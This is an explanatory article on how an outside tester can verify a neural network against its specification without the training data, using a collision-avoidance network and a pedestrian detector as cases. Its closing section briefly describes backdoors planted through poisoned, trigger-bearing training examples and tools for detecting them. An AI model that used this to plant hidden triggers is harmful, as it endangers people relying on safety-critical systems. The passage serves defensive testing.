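# Verifying a neural network against a specification without its training data

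## What is the tester given, and what is withheld?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to examples, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Manufacturers use neural networks in cars and medical devices and want to use them in aircraft. In all these fields, a buyer or regulator may ask for a check by someone other than the maker. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, looked at NASA and nuclear applications and found few ways to check a network beyond testing it on data similar to its training set. They judged this adequate for most systems but not for complex safety-critical ones. An outside tester often cannot do even this with confidence, because the company that trained the network keeps the training data.

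Usually, the developer trains and delivers the network, and a buyer or certification body supplies the specification, the written requirements that the network must meet. A tester independent of the developer receives both and reports whether the network meets the specification. A car maker that buys a camera unit from a supplier, for example, needs such a tester. The car industry's standard form of agreement for this purpose is the "development interface agreement", in which customer and supplier settle who does which work and what evidence they review or exchange. The term appears in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262. Unless a law or standard gives the tester a right to the training data, this agreement decides whether the tester receives it. Makers of medical devices use the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for code that reaches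 them without an adequate record of its development. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) puts trained models from third parties in this category. The device maker must then obtain documentation detailed enough to control the risks.

Developers have several reasons to withhold their training data. Labelled examples are expensive to collect, and a competitor who had them could train a rival network. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods by researchers from the German car industry and its partners, gives proprietary, privacy and security reasons for the spread of models whose insides customers cannot inspect. The same reasons apply to data. Street recordings show faces and number plates, and privacy law may forbid a hospital to pass on its patients' scans. In some projects, not even the developer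 holds the full training set. In federated learning, as described in the AI glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the model. A developer may also have licensed images on terms that allow training but forbid redistribution, and some datasets are too large to send.

### Two networks as cases

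The sections that follow return to two networks, one with very few inputs and one with millions.

The small network, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu), gives collision advisories to unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains where it came from. Engineers first computed a table covering many possible encounters with another aircraft. For each encounter, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the engineers thinned it to 120 million encounter states, and so 600 million scores, it took up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics had perhaps 120 megabytes available.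 Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about a thousand.

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The version researchers study most splits the job among 45 networks. According to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), the system switches between them based on the previous advisory (five choices) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine choices). Those two quantities are therefore fixed for each network, which takes the other five as numeric inputs.

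The large network is a pedestrian detector in a car, chosen to represent a common type of component rather than a particular product. It takes a camera image and outputs boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence value. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. The training data are street images on which human labellers have drawn the boxes.

The two cases differ in size and in their test oracle, which the tester needs to decide whether an output is correct for a given input. The table can serve as the oracle for the collision network because it holds a reference answer for every state on its grid. For the detector, the oracle is normally a person looking at the picture.

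### What a network computes, and how training sets it

A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the collision networks that function replaces any negative sum by zero:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1 turns inputs of 3 and 2 into 1.5 − 2 + 1, so it passes on 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum is −1.5 and the neuron passes on zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the scores.

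Each collision network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. That makes 13,000 multipliers and 305 biases, which are usually all called "the weights". The 45 networks together have about 600,000 weights, which take up about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. An engineer who reads the surrounding program code learns almost nothing about how the system behaves, because the code only multiplies and adds. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) accordingly treats the weights as at least as essential as the code that runs them.

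Training sets the weights. At the start they are random and the outputs are worthless. The developer runs examples through the network, and a formula called the loss function turns the distance between the outputs and the right answers into one number, L. The computer then works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

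$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η fixes the size of the step. The computer repeats this over the whole training set many times.

A network's errors depend on its training procedure as well as its training data. When Julian and colleagues used an ordinary squared-error loss, their network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. When they changed the loss to penalise the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high, the figure rose to between 90 and 94 per cent on the same table. A tester who wants to understand why a network errs would therefore want to know both.

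A trained network runs without its training examples, so an aircraft can carry the 2.4-megabyte network and leave the table on the ground, and a supplier can sell a working network while withholding everything used to train it.

### Training, tuning and test data

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training data to compute the weights and the tuning data to choose between candidate networks. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes how the developer checks accuracy on the tuning data after each pass through the training data, adjusts choices such as the number of layers, and keeps the best version. Finally, developers use the test data to estimate how the finished network performs on examples that were not used to build it.

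The data is divided because networks can overfit. A network can reproduce its training examples very closely, including their chance patterns and errors, and still do badly on new ones. The tuning score overstates performance less than the training score does, but it is still somewhat too high because the developer picked the version that did best on the tuning set.

A test score is trustworthy only if the test examples are independent of the training examples, and examples in different files can still be related. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles*, a document on the UK government's website, lists the patient, the way of acquiring the data and the site among the possible sources of dependence between the two sets. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test is easier than real use. The same is true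 for a pedestrian detector if the two sets contain frames of the same video taken half a second apart. This overlap is called data leakage, and a tester who cannot see the training data cannot look for it directly. When a developer reports 98 per cent on a test set, the tester may have neither the training data nor the test data.

Some developers withhold the training data but provide a test set. *Extending SOUP to ML Models* recommends that the buyer run any available test set to check that the model still works after integration into the product. This can catch a wrong image format or a corrupted file, but a good score is weak evidence that the network meets its specification, because the developer chose the examples and already knew how the network scored on them.

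### Verification and validation

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?", and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?"

ISO 26262 makes the same distinction. As Houben and colleagues paraphrase the standard, verification determines whether a product meets the given requirements, while validation assesses whether those requirements are sufficient to guarantee safety or miss some kind of failure. Engineers usually validate a product by testing it at length, in its complete form and in real conditions.

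Suppose the specification requires the pedestrian detector to find at least 99 of every 100 adults who stand within 40 metres of the car in daylight. Verifying the detector means checking whether it meets this requirement. Validating it means checking whether 40 metres leaves the car room to stop, and whether a requirement about adults in daylight covers the streets where the car will drive. Written specifications for cameras tend to be weak on this last point. The tester's task is primarily verification, but verification can only be as good as the requirements, which is why *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the two "tightly linked".

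A network can be verified without running it. As defined in Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, verification requires objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. This evidence can come from inspection, alternative calculations or document review.

Machine learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is usually the tuning data, and "validation accuracy" is the score on that data. The FDA avoids this usage because its regulations define "validation" specifically. A tester who finds "validated, 98 per cent accuracy" in a supplier's report should ask which meaning the author intended. If the figure is the tuning score, it is probably a little too high, and the supplier has not yet validated the network in Boehm's sense.

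### What the tester may hold

A tester may hold any of the items below, alone or together.

| What the tester holds | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Run chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the specification |
| Weights (white-box access) | Also compute internal values, search for failures systematically and, for some requirements, prove that none exist |
| Documents | Check the developer's account of the design, the data and the tests, and aim new tests at the gaps |
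| Training data | Look for leakage, wrong labels and missing conditions, and repeat the training |

Houben and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to query the model and collect input-output pairs without seeing its architecture or weights. The amount of information this gives the tester varies. A detector that returns only boxes provides less than one that also returns confidence values, because those values show how close each decision was.

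A tester with white-box access must check that the weights they were given match the ones in the product. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists errors that can occur when engineers move a trained model onto its final hardware, including incorrectly represented weights and lower arithmetic precision. Because of such errors, a test result for the developer's file may not hold for the device.

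The documents are often a model card, which reports a model's technical characteristics and test results, and a data card, which describes a dataset, including its size and how it was collected. They can matter even to a tester who has the weights. Julian and colleagues store a score for each advisory and pick the highest, but *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the tables as storing expected costs, so the advisory with the lowest value is chosen. Someone who had the network's 13,305 parameters but no description of its outputs could easily mistake the worst advisory for the best.

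The collision case shows most clearly how much the data help a tester, because there the training data are also the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network with a finite grid of allowed inputs. The engineers run every input, compare each output with the reference, and correct the discrepancies with pieces of lookup table, so that no errors remain. They present this as exhaustive verification against the requirements. It covers only the grid points, so the system must round its sensor readings to the grid before the argument applies. A tester without the reference table cannot attempt this verification.

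Boniol and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for five of the 45 public networks. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it gives a turn advisory. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent for turn advisories, though for a different network. Part of the gap may arise because the public networks were probably trained on another edition of the table. The tables of Boniol and colleagues have nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, compared with 120 million in total in the earlier paper, and they have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation where the networks have nine. If the editions do differ, some of the disagreements are faults of the networks and others are differences between editions, and only someone who holds the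 original training table can separate them.

Access to the data would help less with the pedestrian detector. The tester could look for leakage, count the night scenes and wheelchair users, and correct bad labels. But the developer's images cover only a sample of streets, and there is no table of right answers for the rest.

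## Can a network meet its specification and still be the wrong network?

Any program can meet its specification and still be the wrong program. Kästner's textbook on building products around learned models, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), gives the example of a function that computes the next calendar date. If it always returns the right date in the Gregorian calendar, it meets its specification, but it is useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

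With ordinary software, programmers discover many such gaps while writing the code. A programmer writing rules for recognising pedestrians would have to decide how to treat a person in a wheelchair, and a reviewer could later read that decision in the code. Nobody writes such rules for a network. Mangal, Nori and Orso point out in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that engineers use networks exactly when they have no logical specification of correctness, and the only specification available is a set of inputs with their outputs. A labeller makes the decision about the wheelchair user instead, by drawing a box around them or not. That decision goes into the training data and may never reach the requirements document.

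In *RE for AI*, a set of slides on requirements engineering, Berry (2021) recalls asking AI practitioners how to write a specification for deciding whether a learned system does its task correctly, and says they shrugged.

### Training data as an unwritten specification

Kästner describes examples of inputs and outputs as "partial or implicit specifications". The labels on a pedestrian detector's training images show what counts as a pedestrian. A woman pushing a bicycle counts, a mannequin in a shop window does not, and a man behind a parked van counts even though only his head is visible. If the labels are consistent, the network can learn a requirement that nobody wrote down, but if the images include no wheelchair users, whether it detects them is a matter of luck.

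The written specification is the same in both cases. A tester with the training data could search it for wheelchairs, but one without it has to think of wheelchairs unprompted and then find pictures of them.

The training data would still not replace a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined which software requirements of the car-safety standard ISO 26262 still work for machine learning. They reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is finite, may not represent real use, and often has few examples of the most dangerous situations, which tend to be rare. A specification covers every case of a certain kind, including cases for which no data exists.

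Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard can still be used without a specification. They counted its recommended methods, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the methods remained usable, even for readable software. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26 per cent of the other verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs. A network is close to unreadable, so verifying it depends heavily on testing, and therefore on the specification.

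The collision network's lookup table is an unusually good specification. The table's advice could be unwise, but a tester can count any disagreement with it as an error without asking anyone's opinion. Salay and Czarnecki recommend using machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot acceptably meet the safety requirement. The collision network is a special case under that rule because its engineers needed it only to save memory.

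Salay and Czarnecki give "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" as an example of a requirement that nobody can fully specify. They contrast it with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which engineers can state precisely and program with radar or laser sensors. All pedestrians are obstacles, so a car that only has to avoid hitting things can use the obstacle requirement instead. The substitution fails if the car cannot avoid a collision and has to choose what to hit.

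### A testable requirement for the pedestrian detector

A tester told only to check that a network can "detect pedestrians" does not know what to photograph or when to fail the network. In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) say that a specification for a learned component should define the task, the conditions in which the component is meant to work, and the quality it must reach. They add that correctness has to be probabilistic, because nobody can rule out every error. One of their examples requires 99.9 per cent confidence that the accuracy is at least 95 per cent.

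A buyer might turn "detect pedestrians" into the following requirement. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Roads with a 50 km/h limit, in daylight, without snow or fog |
| Who counts | Every person on foot |
| Minimum size | 50 pixels tall in the image |
| Occlusion limit | At least two-thirds of the body visible |
| What counts as a detection | The network's box and the labeller's box share at least half of the area that they cover together |
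| Permitted miss rate | At most 1 person in 100 |
| Permitted false alarms | At most 1 false box in 1,000 images |
| Confidence level | 99 per cent for both rates |

The requirement needs a limit on false alarms because a detector that filled every image with boxes would miss nobody. It needs a confidence level because the tester sees only a sample of people, and that level helps determine how large the sample must be. A tester with black-box access and suitable pictures can check every line of this requirement.

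A network can nevertheless pass and be unsafe. One reason is the minimum size. The height of a person in the image, h, depends on their real height H and their distance d, both in metres, and on a constant of the camera, here taken as 1,200 pixels:

$$h = 1200 \cdot \frac{H}{d}$$

An adult 1.7 metres tall is 51 pixels tall in the image at 40 metres, so the requirement applies. A child 1.1 metres tall is only 33 pixels tall at that distance and does not reach the 50-pixel minimum until the car is about 26 metres away. A car that travels at 50 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop. The detector may therefore find the child too late and still meet the requirement. The buyer can fix this by stating the limit in metres, as a distance and a body height.

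The requirement also omits wheelchair users, probably unintentionally, since "every person on foot" is a natural definition of a pedestrian. A tester who follows it will collect pictures of people on foot, so a network that has never detected a wheelchair user can pass.

Changing the definition to "every person" is not enough. Suppose that one person in 200 in the test set uses a wheelchair, and that the detector misses all of them but only 0.4 per cent of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is:

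$$0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.004 \approx 0.009$$

The overall miss rate is then 0.9 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent, so the network passes if the test set is large enough. To prevent this, the requirement needs a separate miss rate for wheelchair users, and the test set needs enough of them to measure it. The same applies to people on crutches and people who have fallen in the road. Jöckel and colleagues give a similar example from traffic-sign recognition. Test teams usually collect a representative sample without first listing the conditions it should cover, so the sample may contain too few snow-covered signs. Listing the conditions first helps, but the team can only list those it thinks of.

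### Is measuring a network verification or validation?

Kästner argues that evaluating a learned model is validation, because verification needs a specification and nobody can write down the correct output for every input to a learned model. Developers also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong. A date function that returns one wrong date has a bug, but developers don't usually reject a cancer model because it missed one tumour. They ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose, which is a question about the user's needs.

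He then compares a learning algorithm, which infers rules from data, to a requirements engineer, who infers a specification from interviews with users. On this view, the learned model is itself a specification. The implementation is the generated code that runs the model, and it rarely causes trouble. Measuring the model means asking whether a specification suits the need, which is validation. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug". DeepMind (2019), by contrast, presents adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove "bugs" in learned models.

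The argument fits the wheelchair case well, because the fault there is in the requirement, and measuring the network against that requirement will not reveal it. Kästner adds that people who check a model's fit might ask whether the training data were representative, sufficient and of good quality. A tester without the data cannot check this directly, and therefore lacks an important part of the evidence for validation.

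But the argument goes too far if it means that a tester cannot verify a network at all. The collision network has a table of right answers that exists independently of the network. The detector has no such table, but the buyer wrote a requirement before the test, and a detector that misses 3 people in 100 fails it. Kästner's point is about single outputs, whereas this requirement is about error rates, which people can write down. If a contract treated the supplier's model as the specification, the buyer would also have nothing to enforce, because the model would meet the specification by definition.

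Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of programs mathematically, start from the other side. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that people have to state some requirements because a network cannot learn them from data alone. Their main example is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should cause only a small change in the output. For a network f and a chosen input x̂, they define it as:

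$$\text{for all } x:\quad \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

Here ε is the largest change to the input that the requirement covers, and δ is the largest change in the output that it allows. The requirement applies to every input near x̂, including inputs that are in no dataset. A tester can write it without training data.

Requirements can also come from knowledge of the task. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for its networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This translates into ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the outputs. Software can use the weights to try to prove that the condition holds for every input within those ranges.

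Checking such a property is verification in the ordinary sense, but the property describes only a small part of the network's job. A network that advised "strong left" in every encounter would satisfy the head-on property, and any network that gave the same output for every input would be perfectly robust. Specifications for camera images are harder still to write, because nobody can define "a person in a wheelchair" as a range of pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, and that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers commonly approximate the set with small regions around the training examples, which the outside tester does not have.

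Mangal and colleagues propose probabilistic requirements instead. They think it may be reasonable to accept a network that violates a property only on very unlikely inputs. To apply this, a tester has to know how likely each kind of input is. Mangal and colleagues would estimate that from the available data, but a tester without the training data needs another source, such as an operational profile in the specification or recordings from the places where the product will run.

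Both sides are partly right about the detector. A tester can verify whether it meets its written requirements, whether they concern error rates or logical properties. But a proof that it meets them does not show whether they cover the people on the street, which is a question of validation.

### Partial specifications and requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki accept that the specification of a pedestrian detector will be incomplete. Instead of the complete specification that the standard requires, they ask for the strongest partial specification the developer can write and a set of requirements for the data.

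A partial specification consists of rules with a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

$$\text{for all inputs } I:\quad \text{pre}(I) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{post}(I, F(I))$$

If an input I satisfies the first condition, the network's output F(I) must satisfy the second. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial one may allow several.

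For a network that answers only whether an object is a pedestrian, such rules can settle the clear cases. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very probably a pedestrian, and an object 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall or more very probably is not. These rules leave the answer open for a person in a wheelchair, who is not standing but is under 8 feet tall. The rules can also be wrong about cases that seem clear, such as a shop mannequin, which has all the right limbs. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding rules about context, for example that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window.

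They also use rules about changes to the input. If g is a change that should not matter, such as moving the person one pixel to the right or adding snow to the scene, then the answer should stay the same:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

This kind of rule is convenient for a tester because it requires no right answer, only two answers to compare.

Partial specifications have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. In the rule about the standing body, "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to the image, although such a model is itself partly trained from examples. An outside tester can also have people apply the written definition to each test picture, provided it is clear enough for two people to reach the same answer.

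The requirements on the data state what the examples must cover. Salay and Czarnecki want the examples to cover the whole operating domain, with extra ones from high-risk situations so that the network makes fewer errors there. Wheelchair users in the road, for example, would appear more often in the data than in ordinary traffic. Developers have no settled method for writing such requirements, and Heyn, Mao and colleagues say in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that specifying them "remains a challenge".

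These requirements help the outside tester because a developer can share them without sharing any images. The tester can then build a test set that meets the same requirements, even without knowing whether the developer's data did. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* similarly proposes that engineers extract a widely accepted benchmark for a hard-to-specify concept such as "pedestrian" and use it to look for gaps in both the dataset and the model. An outside tester without the dataset can still use the benchmark to look for gaps in the model.

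### Human performance as the standard

A specification also has to state how much bad weather or blur a network must tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base this limit on human performance. They propose that if a change to an image does not affect human decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

To find the limits, the researchers showed pictures to about 2,000 people online and asked whether each picture contained a car. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, either unaltered or changed by one of eight effects, including frost, blur and a change of brightness. They used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each effect, and five people judged each picture. They measured the visible damage from all eight effects on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and estimated the point at which people's answers became significantly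 worse. For artificial frost on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, the limit was 0.84 for correct answers and 0.91 for unchanged answers.

Hu and colleagues turned these limits into two requirements. For damage up to 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals. For damage up to 0.91, it must keep its original answer as often as it does for pictures with hardly any damage. The second requirement needs no labels.

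Hu and colleagues tested 13 public image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close, including ResNet50, a widely used network that correctly classified 99.57 per cent of the original pictures and 99.07 per cent of the frosted ones. The failures did not surprise the researchers, because the developers had not trained the networks on the full range of image damage that people tolerate.

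This method suits a tester without the training data because it treats the network as a black box and takes its standard from human viewers. The viewers also supply some of the judgement that the labellers put into the training data. Most people will recognise a person in a wheelchair as someone the car must not hit, even if the specification omits wheelchairs. But the test uses that judgement only if the tester includes a picture of someone in a wheelchair.

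However, the requirements compare the network with itself, so a poor network can meet them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that satisfies the accuracy requirement although it is right on only a third of the originals and a third of the altered pictures. A buyer therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as the miss rate of 1 in 100.

The human limits do not carry over to other kinds of images either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, both frost limits fell to 0.61. Someone testing the pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians, in images like those from the car's camera. The viewing time is a modest 1,000 seconds for each effect, from 5,000 judgements of 0.2 seconds. But Hu and colleagues tested only whole-image classification, and left experiments on locating objects for later.

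### What the specification must contain

A tester without the training data needs a specification that contains the information the examples would otherwise provide. Most importantly, it should define each thing the network must recognise and specify how to classify borderline cases such as wheelchair users, people on scooters, people carrying large objects, reflections and posters. The developer has often already settled these cases in its instructions to the labellers. A developer that withholds its data may still be willing to share those instructions, since they need not include any street recordings.

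The operating domain should come with an operational profile, because an overall miss rate means little unless the tester knows the mix of people and conditions it covers. Groups that are rare or at high risk need their own limits. The specification should also state what the network must do outside its domain, for example when snow begins to fall. Jöckel and colleagues warn that test results may not hold outside the domain, and that such situations are often hard to detect.

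The specification should also set rules for the test oracle, stating who labels the test pictures, how much time they have, and what happens when they disagree. It should describe the input format and the meaning of each output, so that the tester does not mistake an error in the test set-up for an error in the network.

Finally, the specification should give the reason for each number. If it gives only "50 pixels", the tester can check only whether the network finds people of that size. If it adds that the car must be able to stop in time, the tester can work out the case of the child and report that the requirement itself is wrong.

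## Why can the tester not retrain the network or read its weights instead?

A tester without the training data might hope to train a second copy of the network and study that, or to read the weights of the delivered one.

### Retraining gives a different network

Retraining needs the data that the developer withholds. Even with that data, the tester would end up with a different network. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a new seed gives new weights. Reusing the old seed may not reproduce the network either, because tiny differences can grow during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much disagreement between two networks as a new seed does,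 although the effect depended on the length of training.

A retrained copy of the network may well get the same test score as the original. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines whether networks with the same test score also behave alike in other conditions. It calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

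One of the paper's simplest examples is a model of an epidemic. In the first weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. Both pairs fit the early data, so the result depends on where the fitting procedure starts. Yet the standard equations put the peak at about 6 per cent of the population for the 5-day infection and about 30 per cent for the 20-day one.

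D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random choices of the final training stage. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, strongly altered ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

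| Test pictures | ResNet-50, per cent correct | BiT, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted how well it would do on the altered ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures.

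The same thing happened with a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A retrained pedestrian detector could likewise match the original in daylight but differ from it in fog or with wheelchair users. Tests of the copy would then mislead the tester about the detector in the car.

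Jordan's results limit this worry. Jordan trained a classifier 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. Test accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent and varied by about 0.15 percentage points, but most of that variation came from the test set's limited size. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test pictures were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new pictures of the same kind would vary by only about 0.03 points. Answers on individual pictures varied much more. For example, 36 per cent of the networks classified one picture correctly. Jordan also found that the small variation in accuracy does not hold when the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures, the situation D'Amour and colleagues had studied.

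Even on familiar pictures, copies with the same accuracy can differ in other properties. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. For 100 test digits, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change to the pixels below a given size could alter the network's answer. At one size, the program succeeded for 54 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 29 between networks, while accuracy varied by only 0.057 percentage points.

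The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The program also had only five minutes per digit, so some of the spread may reflect how easy each network is to analyse. Le and Cao call the work preliminary. But a spread this large still means a proof for one network cannot be carried over to its sibling.

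*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes the variation between seeds when calculating how often medical-imaging papers wrongly claim that one model beats another, which raises the evidence needed for such a claim. An outside tester can also account for this variation without seeing any data, by asking the developer to train several copies with different seeds and report how much they differ on each requirement. If the copies differ widely on a requirement, the developer's process does not control that property, and the tester should test it again after every update.

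### No weight corresponds to a requirement

In ordinary software, specific lines of code often implement a requirement, so a reviewer checking the head-on property could look for the lines that handle head-on encounters. A collision network has 13,305 parameters, and no particular group of them handles those encounters.

A single weight does not even have a fixed meaning. The neuron described earlier, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, passed on 0.5. If an engineer doubles all three numbers, it passes on 1 for the same inputs. If the engineer also halves the weights by which the next layer multiplies that value, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. This works for any positive factor c, because

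$$\max(0,\; c\,z) = c\,\max(0,\; z)$$

The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. A layer's 50 neurons can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, and the outputs stay the same as long as each neuron keeps its connections. Two weight files can therefore look completely different and describe the same function.

Whether the network meets a requirement depends on its weights in combination. In each encounter, some of the 300 hidden neurons output zero and the others output their sums, and which neurons do which changes between encounters, so almost every weight contributes to many kinds of advice. Software can work through these combinations for some requirements, as the next section explains, but a person cannot do so by reading the weights.

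A tester with white-box access can use tools from interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a network. The tester can run pictures through the pedestrian detector, record its internal values, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those values alone whether a picture contains a wheelchair. If the probe succeeds, the network carries information about wheelchairs, but it may not use that information to place its boxes. Training the probe also requires labelled pictures of wheelchair users, and a tester who has those can instead run the detector on them and count the misses.

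These tools are more useful for finding out what to test. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using a tool that highlights the influential parts of an image, a tester could notice the ink and then compare pictures of the same lesion with and without the ink. But no current method can list everything a large network has learned, so even if a tester finds no dependence on ink, the network may still depend on something nobody thought to look for.

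### Recovering training examples from the weights

Since the weights come from the training data, a tester might try to work backwards. Haim, Vardi and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that this is sometimes possible. They used a theoretical result about certain networks that learn to separate two classes and continue training long after they classify every example correctly. The weights θ of such a network approach a sum of contributions from individual training examples:

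$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$$

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and the gradient ∇ gives how the network's output for that example changes with each weight. λᵢ is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. Haim and colleagues searched for images and values of λ that made the sum match the known weights, and recovered recognisable training images from networks trained on a few hundred small images.

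Later work by members of the same group extended the method to more than two classes and to networks built on large pre-trained models. The early experiments identified successful reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an outside tester does not have. A 2024 follow-up avoided this comparison by grouping similar candidates from many reconstruction attempts.

The method recovers mainly the examples near the boundary, not the whole dataset, and it works best when the network is large compared with its training set. A pedestrian detector with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight, whereas 100,000 uncompressed camera images take up about 620 gigabytes, so the weights cannot hold all the image data. A recovered picture of a wheelchair user would be evidence that the data included one, but failing to recover any would not show that the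 data included none.

In the collision case, the tester can run the network on every grid point to get a complete table of the network's answers, including its errors. The tester cannot tell from the weights where these answers differ from the original table or what the correct scores are.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those that carry a certain sticker. It would pass a test on ordinary pictures, because they are very unlikely to contain the sticker.

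Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding wrongly labelled examples that contain the trigger to the training data. A tester who has the data can search it for these examples. A tester without it can examine the trained network, but most tools for doing so need at least a few clean example inputs. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the weights.

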